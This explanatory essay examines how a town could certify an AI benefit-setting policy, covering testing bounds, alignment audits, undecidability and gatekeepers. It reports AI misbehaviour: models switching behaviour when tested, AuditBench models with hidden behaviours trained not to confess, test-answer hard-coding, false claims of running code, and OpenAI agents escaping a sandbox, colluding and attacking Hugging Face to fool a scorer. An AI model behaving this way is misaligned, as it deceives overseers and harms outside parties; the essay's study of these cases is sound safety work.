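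GS and colleagues tried this on 12 policies, produced by applying four training methods to each of three simulated robots. Without noise, two passed. One steered a walking robot and failed in 0.81 percent of episodes, with a bound of 1.04 percent. The other moved a simple robot to a goal and failed in 2.87 percent, with a bound of 3.28 percent. Another policy for the walking robot would have looked excellent if judged only on its task, which it failed 1.46 percent of the time, but it exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 percent of episodes.

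The closest case was a policy for a simulated car. It failed in 4.60 percent of episodes, which is under the limit, but CORE-RL rejected it because its bound was 5.10 percent. If the customer had tested only that setting, without dividing δ by nine, the bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the policy would have passed. When the team added some noise to its actions, the bound was 4.93 percent and it did pass. The noise probably didn't improve the policy's driving, and the verdict near the threshold depends partly on luck.

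Noise in a policy's observations did far more damage than noise in its actions. Random errors scaled to 5 percent of each sensor's range raised the goal-seeking robot's failure rate from 2.87 to 38.89 percent, while errors twice as large in its actions raised it only to 2.96 percent. This is a concern for a town because statistical offices revise unemployment figures after publication, and the policy has to act on the first version.

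CORE-RL also puts a lower bound on average reward, but this bound is much less useful. For the goal-seeking robot, whose average reward was about 22, the bound was −278. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the range of possible rewards, and the robot's range was enormous. On the town's welfare scale of 0 to 10, the same number of episodes would give a margin of only 0.15. But like the theorems about RLHF, that would only bound an average.

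The council could adapt the method by making each episode a simulated history of twenty years and counting it as a failure if welfare ever fell below the floor. The bound would then apply to the whole period, which would avoid the problem of a yearly 5 percent risk building up over two decades. Testing might not take long, since GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify a 5 percent limit at 90 percent confidence, though 100 failures would raise the requirement to 2,275 episodes.

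Such a certificate would still apply only to the simulator's towns, averaged over the starting states the council chose to draw. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of a safe policy covers every state, including a rare one that this town might be in. GS and colleagues tested the method only on simulated robots and say it still needs a trial in a real deployment.

### Decisions that testing can settle

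Tests still provide useful evidence, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to calling them worthless. Suppose a test of 520 prompts is used to distinguish a model that does harm 1 percent of the time from one that does so half as often. If the tested model passes every prompt, the odds that it is the safer one rise by a factor of nearly 14. Even with one failure, they rise by a factor of nearly 7, because the worse model should have failed about five times. If the worse model's harm rate is instead 1 in 10,000, a clean result raises the odds by only 3 percent. Kaur also calculates how much evidence a regulator should want. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the regulator needs 915 clean trials at a 1 percent harm rate and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

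Testers could at least report such figures. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks that found only 16 percent of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Testing would be enough for some of the town's decisions. Suppose an AI system sorts 500 benefit claims a day into complete and incomplete, and clerks check a random 300 of them. If they find no mistakes, one day's work shows with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. That still allows up to five wrong decisions a day, which the council can accept because residents can resubmit claims that were returned by mistake. If the system makes errors on a new form, next week's sample will probably reveal them.

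Setting the yearly rate is harder to test because it produces one result a year, some of its effects take a decade to appear, and the town can't recover spent reserves. The council could test part of the question by paying randomly chosen residents slightly different rates for three months and comparing their debts and employment. It would learn how individuals respond to a small change, but not what happens to the reserves when everyone gets the new rate.

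## Looking for an objective the system does not reveal

Even if the town's policy has passed every test, the council would like to know what the policy is optimising for, because that would help predict its choices in years nobody has tested. Its past choices may not be enough to identify that objective.

A policy might maximise the average year-end satisfaction of everyone who lived in the town when the year began, or only of those who still live there when it ends. If nobody moves, the two averages are equal under every benefit rate, so policies that maximise them will make the same choices. However long a simulator with a fixed population runs, its results cannot show which of the two a policy maximises.

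Then the largest employer closes, and 100,000 of the million residents lose their jobs. Under the high tax rate, they stay in town with a satisfaction of 0.40, while everyone else is at 0.60. Under the low rate, they move away and end up at 0.10, while lower taxes raise everyone else to 0.62.

| Rate | Average for everyone who began the year in town | Average for those who remain |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.58 | 0.58 |
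| Low | 0.57 | 0.62 |

A policy with the first objective picks the high rate, while one with the second picks the low rate because the average rises when unhappy people leave. This involves no deception, and the vendor may have used the second formula without noticing the difference.

Once someone thinks of this, the council can let simulated residents move away, but other pairs of objectives will still agree on every case in the improved simulator. The problem is harder if the policy's choices depend on signs that it is in a test. For example, simulated years might have tidier statistics than real ones, and running more simulated years would not remove that difference.

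### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this as a theorem. An evaluation regime is a finite set of tests, which determines the sequences of inputs and outputs that evaluators can see. For the town, the tests might be 1,000 simulated years. A hypothesis describes how the system would behave in every possible situation, including those outside the tests. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any cue that carries information about whether it is being tested, even if it doesn't understand what a test is.

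Under a given hypothesis, the probability of a particular test record is

P(record) = Σ over cues z of P(z) × Π over steps i of P(inputᵢ | history) × π(actionᵢ | history, inputᵢ, z)

The evaluator's procedure fixes the probabilities of the cues and inputs, and the hypothesis affects only the last factor, π. If two hypotheses give the same π in every tested situation, they give every possible record the same probability. Any rule for passing or failing the system will pass it equally often under both. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The hypotheses that would produce the same records as the true one form its indistinguishability set, and a perfect test score shows only that the system belongs to that set.

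The theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many situations, that the system is flexible enough to respond to cues about testing, and that at least two hypotheses agree on everything tested but differ elsewhere. The third assumption is very close to the conclusion, and the proof takes only a few lines. The theorem's importance therefore depends on whether real systems have such rival hypotheses and whether training ever produces the bad ones.

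Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. During testing, guardrails always mark the safe path. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and the other takes risky shortcuts when there are few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, the cautious agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the other failed 0.008 percent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the cautious agent failed 0.024 percent of the time and the other failed 48.4 percent.

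Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use. It gave the correct label on every new prompt. An evaluator who always announced the test in the same words would have seen perfect compliance and learned nothing about how the model behaved in normal use. But when the instructions conveyed the same thing in different words, the model gave the right label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, so an evaluator who varied the wording would probably have noticed something odd.

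One objection is that training tends to find simple solutions, and a policy with a separate mode for tests is more complicated than one without. Santos-Grueiro replies that about 1,500 examples and ordinary training were enough to produce a policy that switches modes. This shows that such a policy is easy to create on purpose, but not how often one would arise by accident.

The same paper contains a more encouraging result. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, then

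difference in the probability of any action ≤ √(2 × I)

where I measures, in nats, how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If tests and real use look exactly alike, I is zero and the behaviour can't differ. But the resemblance has to be very close. A single yes-or-no cue that identifies tests and real years correctly 55 percent of the time gives an I of about 0.005, which allows a difference of 0.10. The council's entire allowance for failure is 0.05.

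Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to evidence from inputs and outputs, so the paper's suggested alternative is to examine the network's internal activity, which may differ between two systems even when their actions match. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

### Auditing models with known secrets

An alignment audit looks directly for a hidden objective or behaviour. To test whether audits work, researchers need models whose hidden objectives or behaviours they already know. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams audited the model without knowing this, and three found the objective.

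People can't play such a game again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to spot, such as always flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

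The team implanted each behaviour in two ways, either by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or by training it on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of the resulting models stated their hidden behaviour when probed, which the team calls confessing. In their March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 percent of prompts and those trained on documents on 51 percent. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stronger method, which also penalised confessions, reduced these rates to about 1 and 2 percent respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of discouraging confession gives 56 models.

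The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It is told that the target has an implanted behaviour, and it can hold conversations with the target, set its instructions and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. At the end it makes up to ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the behaviour. The experiments covered 13 tool configurations, with 16 runs per target model in each, or 11,648 investigations in total.

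With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded about 37 percent of the time according to the March announcement. The paper later put the figure at 35.5 percent, and the rest of this account uses the paper's figures. Three of the extra tools let the investigator sample from the target differently, by forcing the first words of an answer, having the target write the user's side of a conversation, or having the target continue plain text. These tools helped only when a second AI model wrote large batches of varied prompts for them.

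| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three sampling tools alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forced first words, with batches of prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's side, with batches of prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with batches of prompts | 58.0% |

The averages hide large differences between models. Continuing plain text with batches of prompts succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because those models had learned the behaviour in a similar way. On models that had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind of model best resembles the systems auditors will face.

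### Reading the network's internals

Five of the tools use the model's internal activity, the kind of evidence Santos-Grueiro hopes will distinguish systems that behave alike. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break this activity into features that people can often name, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe it in words.

The internals tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The rate barely changed on models that had received the same training against confession but learned their behaviour from conversations. On models given the stronger training, the tools did worse on average than conversation alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 points depending on how the model had learned its behaviour.

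One model was sceptical about regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific AI laws. In the easiest version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one run out of 16 with conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with two of the tools that used batches of prompts, without access to the model's internals. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. Having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour, because it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic.

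Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence by themselves often failed to improve the investigator's conclusions. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool, as with plain-text continuation, which it never tried in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled it. One pushed the target's internal activity towards honesty, after which the target often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

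In other runs the investigator drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might do better.

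### A later test on the same models

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that doesn't require auditors to find the situation that triggers a behaviour. Auditors train a copy of the model on blatant examples of the behaviour they suspect, but let only a small, random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour with less change than one that doesn't. If too few parameters can change, neither model learns it, and if all of them can, both models learn it.

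The method separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the ordinary model they came from, most clearly when 10 to 20 percent of the parameters could change. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical about AI laws, they were answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. Of the 13 models screened, only these seven clearly showed their behaviour in a preliminary check, so the method may do worse on subtler cases.

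Kane and colleagues also found behaviours that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes generates false claims of having run code when it can't run any. Training that could change 5 percent of the parameters brought this behaviour to 64 percent of the level reached with unrestricted training. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large automated search had found in the model.

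The town could use this method to look for the objective that favours driving people out. It would train a copy of its policy and a comparison policy on examples of cutting benefits when the unemployed are likely to leave, then see which learned faster. But someone would have to suspect that objective first, and the vendor would have to allow the training. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

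### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype not intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

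In the test, each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness, although this was not intended. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

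*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, which is what an outsider might guess. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flags themselves. But they expected the program to read their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they looked for clues about how to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't actually set up.

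Either motive could explain the break-in, but they require different responses. Guarding the answers more closely would have done little to stop agents seeking information about the scorer.

The investigators could distinguish the motives because the agents had written out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for the research group Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared credentials. METR adds that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task but were generally inclined to help one another.

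This motive was reconstructed afterwards, and the reconstruction has weaknesses. METR and Redwood's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, starting more than two weeks after the attack. They answered seven agreed questions, which didn't include how the behaviour arose in training. They couldn't run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model accounted for roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them. A system's written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives its behaviour.

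Still, the explanation fits the sequence of events, and METR checked parts of it by tracing messages back to the agents that sent them. The council might get less evidence than this from its own policy, because a network that returns only a benefit rate leaves no written reasoning.

### How much a clean audit is worth

Real hidden objectives may not resemble the ones implanted in AuditBench's models. They could be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the kind of narrow training they used changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while an objective that develops over the whole course of training may leave more diffuse traces. Real objectives could also be easier to find, because the model may not have been trained to conceal them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to fool an automated scorer, but they described their plans openly in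 their reasoning.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an easier case by training three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but with so few models, the miss rate could be as high as 63 percent and the false-alarm rate as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

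For the town, the type of system probably matters more than whether its objective is natural or implanted. Most of AuditBench's successful methods involve getting a language model to produce text. If the policy is a language model that explains its choices, the council can use these methods. If it only turns statistics into a rate, auditors would have to rely on testing unusual inputs, examining internal activity or retraining the policy.

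An audit that finds a hidden objective is very useful because the council can reject the policy, but a clean audit is less informative. Suppose the council thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its policy has a harmful hidden objective, and its auditors would detect such an objective, if present, 58 percent of the time, the best average in AuditBench. If they never raise false alarms, a clean audit lowers the chance from 10 to 4.5 percent. With the 22 percent average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to 8 percent.

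Even these figures come from an easier task than the council's auditors would face. The AuditBench investigator knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses. The council's auditors would have to decide whether there was anything to find at all, and AuditBench includes no clean models, so it can't measure false alarms.

Repeating the audit may not help much either, because runs by the same investigator on the same model tend to miss the same things. The investigator, using conversation alone, found the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs across the four versions of a model that withholds information when users might harm animals. It never found the scepticism about AI laws in one version of another model, according to the March announcement.

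To reduce the chance of a harmful objective from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the council would need an audit that finds such objectives more than 99 percent of the time. No method tested on AuditBench comes close to that rate across all its models, so the council would also need a safeguard that works whatever the policy's objective is.

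## Choosing what to prove: the model itself or a gatekeeper around it

A proof could provide such a safeguard, because it can cover situations that nobody has tried. The council could try to prove that the neural network itself never sets a ruinous rate. Alternatively, it could leave the network unexamined and put a gatekeeper around it, a simpler program that checks each rate before it takes effect. The council would then have to prove that the gatekeeper blocks every ruinous rate.

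### Why no procedure can judge every program

The council can't buy a checker that reads the code of any AI system and always answers correctly whether it is safe, because no such checker can exist. If one did, then for any program M, we could build a new program that runs M in isolation and outputs a ruinous rate if M ever finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so the checker's answer would also show whether M ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

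Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. It assumes that we already have a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. If the judge accepts some outputs and rejects others, no procedure can decide for every AI system whether all of its outputs would pass. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this rephrases established theorems, and they are more interested in a way to avoid the problem, which is to use only systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input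 of fixed length, so in principle someone could run it on every possible input and check each output with the judge. This is impossible in practice because even an input of 300 bits, less than a line of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The loophole also closes if the network runs in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps working until it decides it is done. Melo and colleagues would reopen it by adding a counter that forces the agent to stop. They note that halting makes it possible to determine whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned.

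Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one finite system doesn't show what it will become. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether its next change will preserve its safety. The theorem assumes that the system can run any program, that some change would make a safe system unsafe, and that a system that never produces an output doesn't count as safe. A single fixed system can still be checked in principle. So if the vendor updates the town's network every spring, the council can keep the old version in use until someone has proved the new one safe.

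Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. This seems too strong, because the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that works for all self-modifying systems. A particular system that may only make changes from a short approved list could still be proved safe, and the paper discusses such restrictions. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that checking some fixed systems must take exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE, a standard conjecture about the limits of efficient computation. But that conjecture would only rule out polynomial-time methods, so there could still be methods that are slower than polynomial time but faster than exponential time.

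### Gatekeepers for programs

Gatekeepers also have limits. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from each program's code whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for refusing them, and every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check.

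If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens. But no rulebook that avoids mistakes can certify every safe program. One program in the paper searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. For two other rules, "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", no such rulebook can certify all the compliant programs or all the violations.

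The uncertified programs don't have to be much longer than the rulebook. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe only if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe but uncertified. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each needed fewer than 950 characters on top of the certifier's own code.

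These results assume that programs can express any computation, that nothing limits how long they run, and that the rules judge only visible behaviour. A time limit makes every question answerable, but a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs, so it can't be much faster than running them in a sandbox. It is more useful to let the gatekeeper reject some safe programs. It then needs only a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, which guards the core of an operating system, works this way. It admits only the extension programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

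Of 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running them for eight steps missed up to 30 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. Programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper are the hard cases.

The town's gatekeeper has an easier task than Pérez-Acle's, because the town's policy submits one of three rates instead of a program. The gatekeeper can examine all three rates every year, but it can't determine from the code how each would affect the town.

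### Proving one particular program safe

When an earlier impossibility theorem, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, drew press attention in 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't preclude practical work on safety. Kang and Kim (2026) explain why in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. Undecidability means that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, just as mathematicians can prove particular theorems although no procedure can decide which statements are provable.

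The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out the harm. Suppose the town receives at least $20 million a year for benefits, and the low, middle and high rates cost at most $20, $40 and $70 million respectively. A by-law sets the high rate only if reserves are at least $50 million and the middle rate only if they are at least $20 million, and otherwise sets the low rate. The invariant is that reserves are never negative.

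- Under the high rate, reserves fall by at most $50 million, and they were at least that.
- Under the middle rate, they fall by at most $20 million, and they were at least that.
- Under the low rate, they don't fall.

So if the town starts solvent, it stays solvent in every future year, including years unlike any on record. The proof takes three lines because each line is about a single step. The proof of the seL4 kernel also relies on invariants, though on a far larger scale.

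Some safe programs cannot be proved safe, and nobody can say in advance how long to search for a proof. Kang and Kim therefore recommend that developers design any system containing an AI agent so that it has a safety proof before deployment, rather than build it first and look for a proof afterwards. Melo and colleagues give the same advice. A council that buys a finished neural network cannot follow this advice because the network has already been built.

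### Proofs about neural networks

If a neural network replaces the by-law, the same argument requires a proof that the network never picks the high rate when reserves are below $50 million or the middle rate when they are below $20 million. Tools for proving this calculate limits on each neuron's output.

In a small example, two neurons in a network take as inputs unemployment u, between 0.08 and 0.10, and a reserves figure r, between 0.2 and 0.3. The first outputs 5u − r, which lies between 0.10 and 0.30, and the second outputs r − u, which lies between 0.10 and 0.22. The network adds the two outputs to get a score and picks the high rate if the score is above 0.45. The tool adds the limits of the two outputs and gets a score between 0.20 and 0.52, so it can't rule out the high rate. But r cancels out when the outputs are added, so the score is 4u, which never exceeds 0.40. The tool missed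 this because it bounded each neuron separately. If it splits the range of r into four equal parts and bounds the score on each, the highest possible score drops to 0.445, which proves that the network never picks the high rate for these inputs.

Better tools keep track of how neurons depend on one another and make fewer cuts, but the number of parts can still grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual competition between these tools, which measured speed and scalability on standard hardware. The field's best-known early success involved a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Past competitions have included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to prove that small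 changes to a particular picture would not change its classification. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters.

Another obstacle, besides size, is that a proof without a model of the world can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. The council could learn that the network never picks the high rate when reserves are low, but not whether this would make residents better off.

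A proof about outcomes has to cover both the network and its surroundings. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the example of a network that controls a power grid, where it may be too difficult to prove directly that the grid stays stable. One alternative is to train a second network as a certificate. It assigns a number to every state of the grid so that, for instance, the number never rises while the controller is running and would have to rise before anything went wrong. Finding a suitable certificate is hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI system can search for it and a small trusted program can check it.

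Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying ordinary code instead of a neural network. An AI system could write this code, or developers could distill a trained network into it. For a town, the result could be an AI-written by-law. Residents could read it, though it might lose whatever the network learned from ten thousand pages of statistics.

### Checking the output instead

The council can get the solvency proof without examining the network by moving the two thresholds from the by-law into a gatekeeper. The network proposes a rate, and the gatekeeper lets it through if the reserves meet the threshold and otherwise substitutes the low rate. The three lines of the proof still hold, whatever the network's objective and however often the vendor retrains it. Melo and colleagues describe the general version, in which a judge examines each output and replaces any that fails with one known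 to pass. This works for any model that always halts, and the main difficulty is writing the judge.

The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. In the town's case it contains the minimum income and the maximum cost of each rate.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, here that reserves never go below zero.
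- The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Each part can be weaker or stronger. World models range from black-box simulators to models that human experts have fully audited. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier at least measures how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. They also require that a system can fully satisfy the specification. A reward with no upper limit always gives the system a reason to push further, whereas under this specification it gains nothing by making a solvent town richer.

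A gatekeeper enforces only its specification. A policy that drives unemployed residents away with low rates would pass the solvency check every year, because low rates are good for the reserves. To prevent this, the specification would have to include the residents' welfare, and then the world model would have to predict it. (Berdoz and Wattenhofer's action restriction has this form.)

The gatekeeper also has to control every route by which the policy can act. Kang and Kim give the example of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the agents' sandbox, but the agents got out through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. A gatekeeper blocks only what passes through it, so someone must show that nothing can go around it. For the town, this is fairly easy if the policy can only name a rate, but much harder if it can also send emails or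 change entries in the payment system.

### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed public money to this approach. In November 2024, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years for a programme led by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

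A year later, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning for the purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source software that AI agents can use to write mathematical models and proofs, and that people can use to check them.

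ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for physical systems under software control and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects that share £22 million and will test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

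Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026 that the direction changed because AI has progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient to AI that runs without gatekeepers. According to the web page, the original demonstrations were based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false. Dalrymple also mentions that results come faster in information technology, which matters if there is less time.

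The change leaves the gatekeeper idea with less evidence than the original plan would have produced, though none of these reasons is that gatekeepers failed. Under the revised thesis, the programme still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. For macroeconomic models, the goal is to make them easier for people to audit, rather than to certify them to act autonomously. Ammann suggests that verification in such fields may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, because causes there are uncertain. A town that wants to certify an AI system's economic decisions would therefore need more than this programme plans to deliver.

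### Whether the model says anything about the town

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build the world model. Earlier criticism, such as the Mars lander example, concerned the gap between verified software and the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, drew more specific objections from readers.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour can hardly be both readable and highly accurate, so they propose to describe people with a set of possible behaviours and prove safety for every member of the set. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology and be sure that it leaves nothing out. Another critic, quoted in the same comments, calls it "risible" to claim that such sets could be both complete and narrow enough to be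 useful.

In the town's example, a set can be too large or too small. The cost of each rate depends on how many people claim the benefit, and the figures above are for 50,000 claimants receiving $400, $800 or $1,400 a year. A set that is certain to include every possibility would allow all one million residents to claim. The low rate could then cost $400 million, and the gatekeeper couldn't prove any rate safe. A set that allows at most 50,000 claimants makes the proof possible. But if a factory closes and 10,000 more people claim, the low rate costs $24 million and the reserves shrink every year, even though the gatekeeper is working perfectly.

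Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong in any given year, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe for 20 years with a probability of at least 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. To reach 95 percent, the chance of error would have to be below about 0.26 percent a year. This calculation is sensible, but someone still has to justify the error rate.

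They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may hold for an AI that plans a takeover, but an AI policy that allocates benefits can ruin a town without an accurate model of it, so the harm it can do doesn't show that such a model is possible.

Their last reply is that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This seems right, but making beliefs explicit doesn't make them true, and whether anyone can model a society well enough is an empirical question.

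Some defenders expect AI to help by making proofs less work to produce. Formal verification has always taken a lot of work, and according to Ammann the effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system, but that is changing quickly. Kang and Kim note that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People need to trust only the program that checks such a proof, not the AI system that wrote it, and Dalrymple and colleagues say the checker can be a few hundred lines long.

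Even that program can have bugs. Two Lean updates in 2026 fixed flaws in the part that checks proofs. AI systems had found or helped find all of these flaws, and an OpenAI agent had used one to "prove" a contradiction. Independent checkers reduce this risk.

Making proofs easier to produce helps most where the proof took the most work, as with operating systems and firewalls. One commenter who agreed with much of the criticism made an exception for software security for this reason. The town's solvency proof is already short enough to check by hand. A more detailed model of the town would need longer proofs, which AI could supply, but the model would also contain more claims about residents that a proof checker can't test.

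When a guarantee depends on assumptions, the council can monitor whether they hold, although the critic who called the claims risible argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The council can count the claimants every month. If the number passes 50,000, the proof no longer applies and the council can set the rate itself.

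## Stating what the society wants in measurable form

The gatekeeper's solvency check protects only the town's reserves. To protect the residents as well, the council has to express their satisfaction as a number and set a minimum for it. The council can do this in several ways, and the same policy may pass under one and fail under another.

Take three residents. Ann is out of work, Ben has a low-paid job and Cara pays a lot of tax. Their utilities under two benefit rates are:

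| Rate | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

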